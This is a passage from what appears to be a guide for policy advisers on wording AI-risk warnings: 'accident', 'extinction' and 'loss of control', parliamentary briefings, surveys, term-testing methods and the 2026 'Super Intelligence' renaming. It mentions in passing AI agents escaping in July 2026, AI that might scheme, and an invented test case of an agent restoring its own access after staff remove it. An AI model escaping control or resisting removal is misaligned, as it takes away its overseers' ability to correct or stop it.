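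The word "accident" can also win agreement to a mild claim that the speaker then uses to support a stronger one. Almost everyone is against AI accidents, so an adviser can easily get a committee to agree that preventing them is a priority. If the adviser later cites this as support for work on preventing human extinction, the committee is treated as having endorsed something it never discussed. Philosophers call this a motte-and-bailey argument, and it is closely related to the strategic polysemy that LaCroix and colleagues criticise. The ambiguity can also hurt the adviser, because universities may spend a minister's "accident prevention" funding on preventing minor robot collisions.

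In *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy*, Krueger (2023) objects for a different reason ("x-risk" is short for existential risk). Krueger expects companies to release dangerous systems negligently, under pressure from competitors, and thinks that "accident" absolves them because it makes the result sound unpredictable. He also objects to "misuse" because it suggests a villain who wants to destroy the world. He calls most of the danger "structural", meaning that, as with climate change, it comes from incentives that reward many people for taking risks. *Clarifications about structural risk from AI* similarly argues that dividing risks into accidents and misuse leaves out the indirect effects of technology.

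Several people who replied to Krueger's post didn't think that "accident" excuses anyone. People call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing, and President Carter's commission on the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power station assigned plenty of blame. One of them thought "structural" was the word that excused everyone, because it attributes the problem to the structure and not to any person or organisation. Others sided with Krueger and pointed out that people who work on road safety are giving up "accident" because it excuses people. Another person replied that the word's real problem is that it sounds minor, since people also use it for breaking a plate. "Catastrophic accident" would fix that, but a minister still wouldn't know from the term what happens.

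Specialists don't agree on the technical meaning either. Grace (2020), in *Misalignment and misuse*, describes a common division of AI disasters into misuse, where the people involved wanted the bad outcome; misalignment, where the AI wanted it and its makers didn't; and accidents, where the people in power didn't want it but it happened through error. A takeover by an unaligned AI would count as misalignment in this scheme, but *Proposal* would call it an accident.

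The word "accident" is useful because it conveys that a disaster can happen without anyone wanting it. Someone who replied to Krueger had explained this to newcomers up to 25 times and found that they still thought of bad actors. A plain sentence can make the same point without making the danger sound small: "The system could kill a great many people even though its makers never wanted it to."

### ControlAI's briefings of UK parliamentarians

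The best-documented case for blunt wording comes from ControlAI, the campaign group that helped Lord Fairfax with his speech on loss of control. *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* (García Martínez, 2025) describes meetings with more than 70 UK parliamentarians from several parties between late 2024 and mid-May 2025. Just over a third were MPs, about as many sat in the House of Lords, and the rest sat in the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. Between 80% and 85% were only somewhat familiar with AI, mostly from occasionally using chatbots such as ChatGPT for simple tasks.

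ControlAI asked British parliamentarians to support a public statement containing the word "extinction". Staffers and MPs who saw it early on said nobody would sign, and García Martínez admits she sometimes believed them. By May 2025, one in three of the parliamentarians she had met had supported it. She considers this better evidence than compliments, because British parliamentarians are polite and rarely tell a visitor that a meeting was a waste of time.

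She advises against opening with only the claim that "AI poses an extinction risk", because the listener asks how, and a campaigner from a little-known group then has to prove it on the spot. She starts instead with the one-sentence statement of 2023, in which AI scientists and company heads said that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority". She then hands over the list of signatories, which includes the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Parliamentarians scan the names, sometimes remark that even Bill Gates is there, and then want to know what worries these people. Some suspect that the executives are exaggerating to attract investors. She answers that independent scientists have signed too, and that some employees were willing to give up millions of dollars in shares to speak out.

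She is blunt about the outcome but careful with everything else. She avoids "AGI" and "frontier systems", explains how developers train AI before mentioning that it might scheme, and looks for phrases that a parliamentarian can repeat to a constituent. After one parliamentarian interrupted her to ask what they could do about it, she began bringing up practical steps earlier. Alarming terms can leave legislators feeling helpless if they don't also hear what action they can take.

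*What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* reports that by February 2026 García Martínez had given 140 introductory briefings, 126 to parliamentarians and 14 to staff alone, and more than 100 parliamentarians had signed. If all of them had signed because of her briefings, the success rate would have risen from one in three to about four in five, which is hard to believe. She gives other reasons for the growth. After the first 40 to 50 supporters, colleagues began to introduce one another to the campaign, and more constituents wrote to their MPs. Fake sexualised images and the speed of AI development had also made the subject feel more urgent.

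The word "extinction" did not stop a large cross-party group of British politicians from signing, although people who knew Parliament well had predicted it would. The results can't show that "extinction" worked better than a softer word would have. ControlAI was reporting on its own campaign, and it had no comparison group that received the same briefing with "catastrophic risk" or "serious accidents" in the statement. Famous names, a meeting of about 45 minutes with a friendly visitor, and persistent follow-up may also have influenced the politicians. Parliamentarians who accepted the invitation were probably more open to the subject than those who ignored it.

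The statement they signed is also milder than the word "extinction" suggests. Its first sentence reports that experts have called reducing the risk of extinction a priority, which is true whether or not the signatory agrees. The statement does say that superintelligent AI would compromise national and global security. But it also praises specialised AI for helping science and medicine, and it asks the government to keep its promise to introduce binding regulation of the most powerful systems. A politician could sign it while thinking that extinction is very unlikely.

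García Martínez also explains how she decides whether to act on criticism. She considers how many people made it, and she needs much more evidence to change a message she cares about. Ignoring the early warnings turned out well for her. But a campaigner who applies that rule to every unwelcome reaction could keep a bad term for years, and campaigners who succeed are more likely to write up their lessons than those who fail.

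### Which AI risks move the public

The main evidence against leading with extinction is a survey of Americans in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, from November 2025. It tested 18 messages, three on each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. Each respondent answered 15 questions. In each question, they saw four messages chosen at random and picked the most and least compelling reasons to take action, such as signing a petition or contacting a representative.

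Jobs and children were the strongest themes. Existential risk was the weakest overall and ranked last or second-to-last in most groups, though it ranked fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24. The theme generally mattered more than the style of the message, but one sentence about an AI therapist that made the user "doubt what's even real anymore" lowered the average for mental health. Without that sentence, respondents picked the mental health messages as best about as often as worst.

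This method measures only how the messages compare with one another. Suppose someone finds a message about extinction very worrying and one about their children slightly more worrying. They will choose the one about children whenever the two appear together, so the extinction message will score badly even though it might have persuaded them by itself. A winning message may also not persuade anybody to act. People in the accompanying focus groups cared a lot about jobs but rarely saw their own job as a political matter, and often thought it was up to them to retrain.

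*From Catastrophic to Concrete* offers psychological reasons for the result: people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth and pay more attention to what has affected them personally. These reasons are plausible, but the paper concedes that it has no direct evidence that they affect how people respond to messages about AI. Two of its four writers work for the Seismic Foundation, which wants to mobilise the public on AI, so the survey also comes partly from campaigners.

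The survey is consistent with ControlAI's experience, because survey respondents compared single sentences, while the parliamentarians had most of an hour to ask questions. A campaign that needs a million signatures may do well to begin with jobs or children. An adviser briefing one minister on loss of control has time to explain it, and the minister won't learn about it if the adviser talks about jobs instead.

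### Whether talk of extinction distracts from present harms

Many critics of words such as "extinction" think such words draw attention away from harm AI is already doing. A 2023 *Nature* editorial, quoted in *Big bang, low bar*, asked people to stop talking about an AI doomsday tomorrow "when AI poses risks today". A House of Lords body called apocalyptic fears exaggerated and said they must not distract policymakers from more immediate issues, though it would not rule out catastrophe (described in *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*). *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) also says that none of the developments needed for an existential catastrophe had appeared, citing the absence of strategic misalignment. That part is out of date because OpenAI's agents escaped in July 2026, but the argument about neglected harms doesn't depend on it.

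*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested the claim in three online experiments with 10,800 people between February and June 2024. Participants in the first and third experiments were American, and half of those in the second were British. One group read five news headlines with short introductions about AI as a threat to humanity. Other groups read about AI's immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that they would differ in content but not tone.

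People who read about existential threats rated AI as more capable of causing them, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. The table shows what the same headlines did to ratings of immediate harms, such as bias and misinformation:

| Rating of immediate harms | First measurement | Repeat in June 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them (1 to 5) | +0.18 | +0.12 |
| Likelihood within ten years (1 to 10) | +0.36 | +0.07 |
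| Impact if they happen (1 to 10) | −0.42 | +0.11 |

A distraction would show up as a negative number, and only one of the six figures is negative. That figure narrowly missed statistical significance after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for running multiple tests, and the effect disappeared in the larger repeat experiment. Only the first figure, an increase, was clearly significant after the correction. People still rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones, whatever they had read.

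So an adviser who mentions extinction probably won't make a listener care less about biased software. But five headlines are limited exposure, and the complaint is about more than opinions. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the experiments leave open what happens to institutions' agendas, funding and regulatory attention. A committee that spends all its hearings on superintelligence has none left for hiring software, even if every member still thinks hiring software matters.

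Gilardi told the University of Zurich that public discussion shouldn't be "either-or". In a briefing, the adviser can name both kinds of danger and then say which the proposed measure would address. A rule requiring companies to report serious incidents could help with both, while a limit on the computing power used in training would do little about fake images made with small models.

### Warnings that lose their second half

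People can also repeat a blunt warning in a form that defeats its purpose. In *Method, Mind, and Morality*, Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans (2026) studied how people make sense of AI, using about 370,000 newspaper articles, 1.4 million social media posts, and 57 interviews with 44 AI professionals in 2021 and 2023. They found that people coped with a fast-moving and confusing subject by simplifying it, and lost details as they did so.

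Their example is a warning that superintelligence is coming, so governments need to regulate the industry strictly. Listeners may shorten this to "superintelligence is coming", which excites investors and entrepreneurs who want to get there first. Sam Altman has said that Yudkowsky, who has spent decades warning about such systems, played a critical part in the decision to start OpenAI. Krishnamoorthi's quick turn from *The Matrix* to competition with China may be a similar case.

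Strong words can also make people stop listening. One interviewee, whom the study calls Sergio, said that when people use "catastrophic" or other big-sounding words, "I switch off completely". He is only one person, and he works in AI, so he may have heard such words too often. Anthis and colleagues say their study can't establish what effects a message has. They offer the idea that a warning can backfire as a plausible mechanism, supported by one famous case.

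People shorten mild messages as well as blunt ones, so softer wording doesn't reliably prevent distortion. "AI accidents could be catastrophic" may become "AI has accidents", which doesn't imply that any new policy is needed. A better precaution is to write a sentence that still conveys the warning when someone repeats only half of it. "Superintelligence is coming, so we need rules" fails this test because its first half could be used as an advertisement. "Nobody knows how to control superintelligence, so nobody should build it yet" is better because either half would discourage a careful investor.

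### When clarifying becomes steering

Every choice of words influences the listener a little, so an adviser can't avoid influence altogether. Roughly, wording goes too far when it works only as long as the listener doesn't fully understand it. Before using a term, an adviser can ask whether a listener who agreed would object after learning everything the term covered and what the adviser meant to do with the agreement.

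Suppose an adviser asks a minister for £10 million for "research on preventing AI accidents". The minister pictures driverless cars and agrees. The adviser spends £9 million on keeping future systems from taking over. When the minister finds out, they would naturally say, "That isn't what I agreed to", so the wording steered them into agreeing. The adviser could have said, "The research covers accidents of every size, but most of the money would go towards stopping future AI systems from escaping human control." The minister might then have refused, but a speaker who isn't willing to risk refusal by being honest is relying on the misunderstanding.

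Blunt terms can also mislead. A speaker who says "extinction" to get attention but means a long power cut misleads listeners as badly as one who says "accident" but means extinction. The same applies to talk of present harms. Meredith Whittaker, president of the messaging service Signal, said in November 2025 that "AI is already killing us today", as quoted in *Humanity in the Age of AI*. In the same sentence she named unemployment, surveillance, disinformation and the concentration of power, so her audience could judge whether "killing" was fair. A headline that quoted only the first half would mislead readers by leaving out the harms she meant.

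*From Catastrophic to Concrete* suggests mobilising people around harms such as suicides linked to chatbots, and using that pressure to win safety tests, independent audits and liability rules that would also guard against catastrophes. A parent who campaigned for such a law would probably not mind learning that it was also meant to prevent catastrophes if the tests protected teenagers, but would have good reason to object if the law did little for teenagers and the organisers had always known this. Stating both purposes from the start removes doubt about the campaign's aims. The paper does this openly, but a campaign leaflet based on it might not.

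ControlAI's supporters could raise the question too. The statement they signed calls for binding regulation, but the group now argues for a prohibition on superintelligence. García Martínez doesn't claim that all the signatories want a prohibition. If somebody did use the figure of 100 to show support for one, a signatory who favours regulation but opposes a ban would be right to complain. The campaign would have to ask the signatories again.

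A listener's objection counts in this test only if they would say that they had agreed to something else. Some may object simply because they dislike the policy, and an official who opposes all regulation will object to any honest description of it. No briefing can include everything, so an omission counts only if it could have changed the decision. Advisers are poor judges of their own wording, and a colleague who disagrees with the policy will usually give a more reliable answer.

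García Martínez tells campaigners never to change the message to please one party, because people will notice. An adviser who says "accident" to one committee and "extinction" to another could ask whether either chair would feel misled on learning what the other was told. If so, that chair's committee needs the fuller description.

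## How to test a term before using it

A desk check can only catch the misreadings that somebody in the office thinks of. To find the others, an adviser has to ask people who resemble the audience. A full test has five steps:

1. Write down the intended meaning, and which readings would count as wrong, before talking to anyone.
2. Interview about ten people who resemble the audience, one at a time.
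3. Ask each person to explain the term, alone and in its usual sentence, and to say what policy it suggests.
4. Revise the wording, ask a specialist whether it is still accurate, and try it on a few new people.
5. If two or more candidates remain, compare them in a randomised trial, in which chance decides who reads which wording.

Most briefings need only the first four steps. A trial makes sense for a term that will appear in a statute or in years of campaign material. *Informing public perceptions about climate change* (Wong-Parodi and Bruine de Bruin, 2017) gives three reasons why people skip testing altogether: they see no need for it, don't know how to do it or don't want to pay for it.

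### The mental-models method

The procedure is a short version of the mental-models method, which researchers at Carnegie Mellon University developed about 30 years ago. A mental model is the set of beliefs a person uses to work out how something behaves. Like the frames Entman described, these beliefs shape how people interpret anything new.

Morgan, Fischhoff and colleagues (2001), in *Mental Models Interviews*, first draw the experts' understanding of a risk as an influence diagram, a chart with arrows from each factor to the ones it affects. Interviewers then get members of the audience to talk as much as possible about the risk, while introducing as few ideas and terms of their own as they can. Researchers give a questionnaire to a larger sample to estimate how common each belief is. In the next steps, described in *Assessing what to address in science communication* (Bruine de Bruin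 and Bostrom, 2013), the team compares the experts' beliefs with the audience's, writes material that addresses the differences, and tests it in a randomised trial.

The comparison can reveal gaps in either side's knowledge. In Issues in Science and Technology's *Mental Models for Scientists Communicating With the Public*, people interviewed about radon gas assumed that it contaminated a house for a long time, like toxic waste, but owners can readily fix the problem. In a Kenyan study, farmers had rejected a disinfectant dip for poultry carcasses, and the experts didn't know that shoppers were afraid of the chemicals.

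The order of the questions matters. Bruine de Bruin and Bostrom describe interviews about smart meters, which utilities were installing so that they could charge more for electricity at peak times. The interviewers first asked what people had heard about smart meters, and found that people expected advice on saving electricity with each appliance. Asking about peak prices first would have taught people what the meters were for and hidden their misunderstanding. For the same reason, interviewers shouldn't correct anyone until the end. Experts on the subject find this especially hard.

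Plain words need testing too. Some survey designers asked about "prices in general" to avoid the word "inflation". Some respondents took this to mean inflation, but others thought of prices they had paid themselves, and the answers varied much more than when the question used the word "inflation".

### What people thought "mitigation" meant

*Public Understanding of Climate Change Terms* (Bruine de Bruin, Rabinovich and colleagues, 2021) is a good model for interviews about vocabulary. It reports interviews with 20 Americans, aged 19 to 74 and with varied views on climate change, about eight terms from IPCC reports. Interviewees rated how easy each term was to understand, from 1 (not easy at all) to 5 (very easy), explained what it meant and suggested improvements.

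| Term | Ease | What some interviewees thought of | A suggested rewording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mitigation | 2.48 | Mediating in an argument, avoiding the cost of a lawsuit | "To stop climate change (from getting worse)" |
| Carbon neutral | 3.11 | Zero emissions | "No net increases in carbon dioxide in the air" |
| Unprecedented transition | 3.48 | An unexpected change | "Making big changes together to stop climate change" |
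| Tipping point | 3.58 | A person's breaking point | "Point at which we can no longer undo climate change" |
| Sustainable development | 3.63 | Housing and infrastructure | "Environmentally friendly growth" |
| Carbon dioxide removal | 4.10 | Removal from somewhere unclear | "Taking CO2 out of the air" |
| Adaptation | 4.25 | Turning a book into a film | "Make changes to survive climate change" |
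| Abrupt change | 4.65 | A sudden storm, a personal decision | "A very serious change in a very short time" |

In *Climate change challenge*, Ignon reports that seven of 20 people could not say what "mitigation" meant, and more than half connected it with law or insurance. In IPCC reports, it means cutting greenhouse gas emissions or absorbing more of the gases, so someone who thinks it refers to lawsuits can't judge a mitigation policy.

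A high rating didn't guarantee understanding. "Abrupt change" seemed the easiest term, but only one person connected it with climate and weather. *Public understanding of climate change terminology in Germany* (Wege, Bruine de Bruin and Kause, 2024) found the same problem in 24 interviews. Interviewees rated the German phrase for "mitigation of climate change" 4.04 out of 5 on average, although 11 of them were unfamiliar with it.

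Rewording can also introduce errors. The IPCC defines a tipping point as a threshold beyond which a system changes and does not return to its earlier state, even if the cause weakens. *A quick guide to climate change jargon* (Bruine de Bruin, 2021) translates this as "when it is too late to stop effects of climate change". But even after one ice sheet passes its tipping point, people could still prevent a great deal of other damage, so a reader of the translation might give up too early. A specialist should catch this kind of mistake in step 4.

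*How the phrasing of climate change terminology impacts people's understanding* (Reinsberg, Wallot and colleagues, 2025) tested whether the rewordings worked, which the 2021 interviews had not done. The study had 285 participants, most of them highly educated and living in Germany. Each person read either the original IPCC sentences or revised ones and then defined the terms. Two coders, who did not know which version a person had read, scored each definition 0, 0.5 or 1. The average score rose from 0.54 with the original sentences to 0.66 with the revised ones, but when each term was tested separately, only "tipping point" and "carbon dioxide removal" clearly improved. People who read the revised sentence about "adaptation" felt they understood the term better, but their definitions were not clearly better.

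Some of the gain may also have come from copying. The revised sentence about tipping points included "where it is too late to stop climate change", which a participant could repeat as a definition. Asking participants for an example makes copying harder.

### How many interviews are enough

Bruine de Bruin and colleagues heard 88% of the misunderstandings in their first ten interviews and no new ones after the seventeenth. In Germany, 93% of the themes had come up by the tenth. Probability helps to explain why such small numbers work. If one reader in five misreads a term, the chance that all ten interviewees read it correctly is 0.8^10, or about 11%. Ten interviews therefore catch at least one misreading with probability

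1 − 0.8^10 = 1 − 0.107 = 0.893, or about 89%.

The table gives the same probability for other cases:

| Share of the audience that misreads the term | 5 interviews | 10 interviews | 20 interviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| One in three | 87% | 98% | over 99% |
| One in five | 67% | 89% | 99% |
| One in ten | 41% | 65% | 88% |
| One in twenty | 23% | 40% | 64% |

These figures assume that the interviewees resemble the audience and that the interviewer recognises a misreading. Ten interviews without a misreading don't prove that a term is safe. If a quarter of the audience would misread it, there is still about a 1 in 18 chance that all ten interviewees will understand it correctly.

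Interviews can't show how common a misreading is. Reinsberg and colleagues found that only 3% of people in their experiment confused "mitigation" with mediation or negotiation, compared with the 35% they cite from the American interviews. The two samples differed in education and country, so neither figure is a good estimate for legislators.

### How many people a trial needs

Suppose that 50% of readers understand the current wording and the adviser hopes that 60% will understand a new one. If p₁ and p₂ are these two shares, the number of people needed in each group is roughly

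n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

The 1.96 sets the significance level at 5%, so if the wordings were equally clear, the trial would wrongly find a difference 5% of the time. The 0.84 sets the power at 80%, so the trial would detect a real improvement of this size four times out of five. The result is

n = 7.84 × (0.25 + 0.24) ÷ 0.01 = 384.

A slightly more cautious formula gives 388, so the trial needs about 390 people per group, or 780 in all. Detecting a larger improvement takes fewer people, about 40 per group for a rise from 50% to 80%.

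The House of Commons has 650 members and the US Congress has 535, so neither could supply the 780 participants a trial needs, even if every member took part. If only 10% agreed to participate, as in Field's survey of AI experts, the researcher would have to invite 7,800 legislators. Those who took part would have seen the term, so they could not be fresh readers in the next test.

### Who can stand in for legislators

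Staffers are probably the best stand-ins for legislators when testing a written briefing, because they often read it first and summarise it. If they misread a term, the legislator may never learn the correct meaning. However, a staffer who covers technology may understand a term that would confuse the legislator in a debate.

Former officials can help answer the question about policy because they know what a department would do with a phrase. But some left government before the term came into use, and others have since joined think tanks or AI companies and learned the specialist meaning.

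The public is the only group from which an adviser can easily recruit hundreds of people. Testing a term on them can reveal everyday misreadings but may miss those specific to officials. An official in London, for example, might take "alignment" to mean matching another country's regulations, but few members of the public would. Advisers also can't safely assume that officials will know whatever the public doesn't. *Public perceptions of climate tipping points* notes that awareness of these tipping points is low among climate negotiators as well as the British public.

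A sensible compromise is to interview staffers and former officials and run any trial on the public. People who can't spare half an hour for an interview may still answer a few open questions in writing. *How Dutch orthopedic healthcare professionals perceive antibiotic resistance* used questionnaires instead of interviews for this reason.

### Language models as simulated readers

An adviser could also ask a language model to play a minister and explain a term. Researchers have mostly tested how well such simulations predict survey answers, rather than misreadings. In *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?*, Bafna, MacComas and colleagues (2026) used GPT-4.1, a 2025 model, to simulate 1,271 residents of the Baltimore area. They based each simulated resident on a real person's background and answers to 258 earlier questions, and registered predictions for 22 new questions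 before the survey took place.

The simulations were fairly good at predicting which questions would get high or low average answers, with a rank correlation of 0.71, where 1 is a perfect match. But the simulated residents agreed with one another too much. For example, 85% said they walked a few times a week, compared with 16% of real residents. They also claimed to know more than real residents did, with only 4% saying they knew nothing about a neighbourhood called Homeland, compared with 56% of real residents.

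Tests that use a language model to simulate readers can miss problems with jargon. The model has probably come across specialist definitions of "loss of control", and a simulated minister who knows the definition won't misread the term. If the simulated readers all answer alike, a hundred of them reveal little more than one. Bafna and colleagues did not test whether simulations can predict what readers will misunderstand or how different wordings will affect them. Newer models may imitate people better, but they may also know more about AI policy.

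Other recent work is similarly discouraging. *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* (Smith, 2026), a Pew Research Center study, found that simulated people were poor guides to public opinion, particularly for some groups, including Republicans and Black adults. *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* (Smith, 2026) found that they also tended to exaggerate differences between groups, so an adviser who simulated one party's legislators might get an exaggerated picture of their views. *What Is a Simulated Respondent Worth?* (2026) warns that polling many models cannot substitute for polling real people.

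Advisers can still use models to find possible misreadings to listen for in real interviews. *More Parameters Than Populations* (2025) describes simulated interviews used in adapting an American questionnaire for South Africa, with mixed results. If a model's output suggests that an official might take "loss of control" to mean losing a supplier, the adviser can listen for that. An adviser learns very little when the model produces no misreadings.

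### A test of "loss of control"

Suppose an adviser wants to write: "The department should plan for loss of control of advanced AI." The intended meaning covers both the active and the passive form of loss of control. The interviewer could ask:

1. "What comes to mind when you think about risks from AI?"
2. "Please read this phrase aloud: loss of control. Have you heard it used about AI? What does it mean to you?"
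3. "Now please read the full sentence. How would you explain it to a colleague who missed the meeting?"
4. "Can you give me an example of what might happen?"
5. "If the minister accepted this advice, what should the department do first?"
6. "How would you have put it?"

The only prompt the interviewer needs is "Can you tell me more about that?" The adviser should fix the scoring rule before the first interview. This one uses the same three scores as Reinsberg and colleagues:

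- **1 point:** the person describes an AI system that people can no longer direct, correct or stop, for whatever reason.
- **0.5 points:** the answer is compatible with this meaning but too vague to be sure, even after the request for an example.
- **0 points:** the person describes something else or doesn't know.

The scorer also marks every answer that would lead to the wrong policy. "I don't know" scores 0 but isn't a misreading, because someone who knows they don't understand may ask. These answers are invented:

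| Answer | Score | Misreading? |
|---|---|---|
| "It keeps going and nobody can switch it off." | 1 | No |
| "We rely on it so much that we couldn't step in." | 1 | No |
| "AI gets out of hand." | 0.5 | Unclear |
| "An American company cuts us off, so we should buy British." | 0 | Yes |
| "No idea." | 0 | No |

Two people should score the answers separately, because one scorer may be too generous. Bruine de Bruin and Bostrom regard 70% agreement between scorers as relatively good when the scoring is complicated. The answer about policy helps reveal a misreading but shouldn't earn points, since two people can understand the danger correctly and want different laws.

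If two of the ten interviewees talk about foreign suppliers, the adviser should revise the sentence. "The department should plan for AI systems that people can no longer correct or stop" is clearer, but a specialist might object that it leaves out systems that people could stop only by accepting major losses. The next draft could include them.

A trial could then compare the original sentence with the new one. Since the new sentence contains most of the definition, the trial should ask people to apply it. Participants could say whether the sentence covers each of four cases:

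- An AI agent keeps restoring its own access after staff remove it. (Yes)
- A benefits office can't correct its AI system's mistakes, because nobody understands the system and payments would stop without it. (Yes)
- A foreign supplier withdraws an AI service that works normally. (No)
- Thieves copy a model's files. (No)

A participant passes by getting all four cases right. Someone guessing would pass about 6% of the time. Suppose 195 of 390 people pass with the original sentence and 234 of 390 with the new one. The improvement is 10 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from about 3 to 17. The new sentence is better, but 40% of its readers still failed, so the adviser should look at which cases they got wrong before using the sentence.

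Such a trial doesn't have to cost much. *Consumer understanding of climate targets is low and hard to improve* paid participants in one short online study $0.67 each. At that rate, 780 people would cost about $520, plus any recruitment website fees.

### How tests go wrong

The most common mistake is probably to ask whether people like a term or find it clear. An official may like "AI safety" because it sounds responsible, but think it means child protection. Ratings are quick to collect, but "adaptation" would have passed a test based on them alone.

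Listeners may also be too polite to admit confusion. If García Martínez is right that British parliamentarians rarely criticise a visitor's meeting, few of them will answer "no" to "Is that clear?" Asking how they would explain the sentence to an absent colleague makes confusion harder to hide. Group discussions are risky too, because people tend to hold back beliefs that the rest of the group doesn't share.

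Testing a label without its usual sentence can mislead, because the sentence can make the label clearer or more confusing. "Loss of control" alone may suggest a skidding car, but not once the sentence mentions AI. In the 2021 interviews, the rating for "carbon neutral" rose from 3.11 to 3.75 when people read it in a sentence, while the rating for "adaptation" fell from 4.25 to 3.63, probably because the IPCC's sentences were long and wordy. If the minister will hear the sentence in a speech, the interviewer should read it aloud once and not show it on paper.

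## What to do when a term is renamed or changes meaning

A term that worked well in interviews can start to mislead people a year later if someone with authority gives it a new meaning. This happened to "superintelligence", which specialists had long used for AI far beyond human ability. On 29 September 2026, President Trump signed *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence* (2026), an executive order that tells federal departments and agencies to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" instead of "artificial intelligence" or "AI".

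### What the order changed

Trump had wanted a new name for artificial intelligence for some time. TweakTown's *President Trump wants to rename 'Artificial Intelligence' to something else* describes him criticising the existing name at the "Winning the AI Race" summit in Washington in 2025. He announced the new name, "super intelligence", at the United Nations on 22 September 2026, in a speech that also promised to encourage the technology and not rein it in (Stan, 2026, *Trump renames AI 'super intelligence' at the UN*).

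The order covers letters, websites, reports, policy papers and other documents that are not statutes. The law firm Wiley explains in *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”* (2026) that existing statutes, regulations, contracts and grants keep the old term until somebody amends them. The order takes its definition of Super Intelligence from the statutory definition of AI. That definition uses the broad OECD wording that Krafft and colleagues recommended, so in federal documents the term Super Intelligence now includes licence plate readers.

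The borrowed definition may be temporary. Dickey, in *AI by any other name?*, notes that Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology assistant, had 60 days to submit proposed legislative language covering a federal definition of Super Intelligence and possible changes to the statutes that mention AI. The deadline was 28 November, but it is unclear whether he met it, since a draft for the president need not be public. On 6 December, Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, still gave the borrowed definition as the order's meaning.

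### The case for the new name

According to the order, today's technology far exceeds what people imagined when the term "artificial intelligence" was first used. It says frontier systems do much more than imitate parts of human intelligence, because they amplify human ingenuity and help people achieve things that used to be impossible. Trump made the same point in early December when he said, "It's not artificial, it's super."

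This view has some merit. "Artificial" can suggest a fake, as in artificial flowers, and officials who think AI only imitates intelligence may underestimate it. The old name wasn't a neutral description either. Sinha (2026), in *Artificial or ‘Super Intelligent’?*, recalls that the computer scientist John McCarthy chose it in 1955, in a funding proposal for a summer workshop, largely to set the project apart from the rival field of cybernetics. That branding has lasted seventy years, so a new name could last too. The new name might even make people more cautious. Trump added that the technology might sometimes be "too super" and that "we have to be a little bit careful with that".

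The drafters also avoided some of the usual problems with renaming a term. Agencies don't have to rewrite old documents, and because the definition is borrowed, no company immediately gains or loses a legal duty.

But the order's reasons are about "today's frontier systems", while its definition includes every spam filter. If the government wanted a grander name for the most capable models, it could have given that name only to them.

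### The objections

Most critics object that the term already had a meaning. Croxton (2026), in *'Super Intelligence'*, describes the change as rebranding AI "with an existing term of art". Tech Times UK's *Trump's 'Super Intelligence' Rebrand Creates A Bigger AI Problem* (2026) makes the same complaint in its headline. Sammons (2026), in *No, It's Not "Super Intelligence"*, considers Trump's renamings usually relatively harmless but expects this one to have wide-ranging consequences.

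Others dislike the connotations. Litt (2026) argues in *Why Trump’s Rebrand of Artificial Intelligence to Super Intelligent Matters* that the shared language around AI already puts too much emphasis on intelligence and too little on artifice. Sinha objects to both "AI" and "SI", and to much of the field's vocabulary, arguing that comparisons with human minds misdirect public concern and legislation. Sinha's argument gives an adviser no reason to prefer "AI" to "SI". A stronger reason to prefer "AI" is that "superintelligence" already had a meaning, and this objection applies even if "Super Intelligence" is the better description.

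The new name can also mislead because, in Washington, "intelligence" often means spying. Its critics seem to have overlooked this. In October, Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, that includes the vice president and the treasury secretary (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). Someone who missed the renaming could easily take the group for a new spy agency.

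### How a ban on superintelligence becomes a ban on AI

On 23 September, the day after Trump's speech, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill to ban artificial superintelligence, according to ABC News' *Sen. Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence, create Dept. of AI* (2026). Six days later, the executive branch adopted nearly the same word for all AI.

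The sponsors' summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, has its own definition. It covers AI systems that match or exceed human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. It also covers systems capable of planning and carrying out the disempowerment of humanity. This is already wider than the usual technical sense, because a system that only matches people counts. The table applies the three meanings to three systems:

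| System | Technical sense | Sanders and Casar's bill | Executive order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spam filter | No | No | Yes |
| A leading AI agent of late 2026 | Probably not | Arguable | Yes |
| A future system that far outperforms experts in nearly every field | Yes | Yes | Yes |

A court would apply the definition in the bill, so the order can't turn the bill into a ban on spam filters. But an official who knows the word from agency memos may see the title without reading the bill and conclude that Sanders wants to ban all AI. That would be alarming because the bill provides for up to 20 years in prison. An opponent could encourage the mistake by accurately quoting the bill's title next to the order's definition.

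The opposite mistake may be more common. Giella reports that the White House has started a competition in which children explore "super intelligence". A legislator who has seen pupils use "super intelligence" for a school project may reasonably think that a warning about superintelligence escaping human control is out of date. Both mistakes are still predictions, like Arnold's about "slow takeoff".

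Spelling doesn't reliably show which meaning is intended. Technical writers usually use one lower-case word and the order uses two capitalised ones, but nobody can hear the difference in a meeting. Writers also mix up the spellings. Giella's article sometimes uses "superintelligence" for the order's term, and Representative Ted Lieu has written "super intelligence" when he meant the technical sense.

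An adviser can prevent both mistakes by describing the systems:

| Sentence in a briefing | Safer version |
|---|---|
| "The bill would ban superintelligence." | "The bill would ban AI that matches or exceeds people across a broad range of tasks. It would not ban AI in general, which federal documents now call 'Super Intelligence'." |
| "We are worried about superintelligence." | "We are worried about future AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every field." |

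The first replacement needs one more sentence in a full briefing, because the bill would also pause the development of advanced AI until a new federal regulator had set rules.

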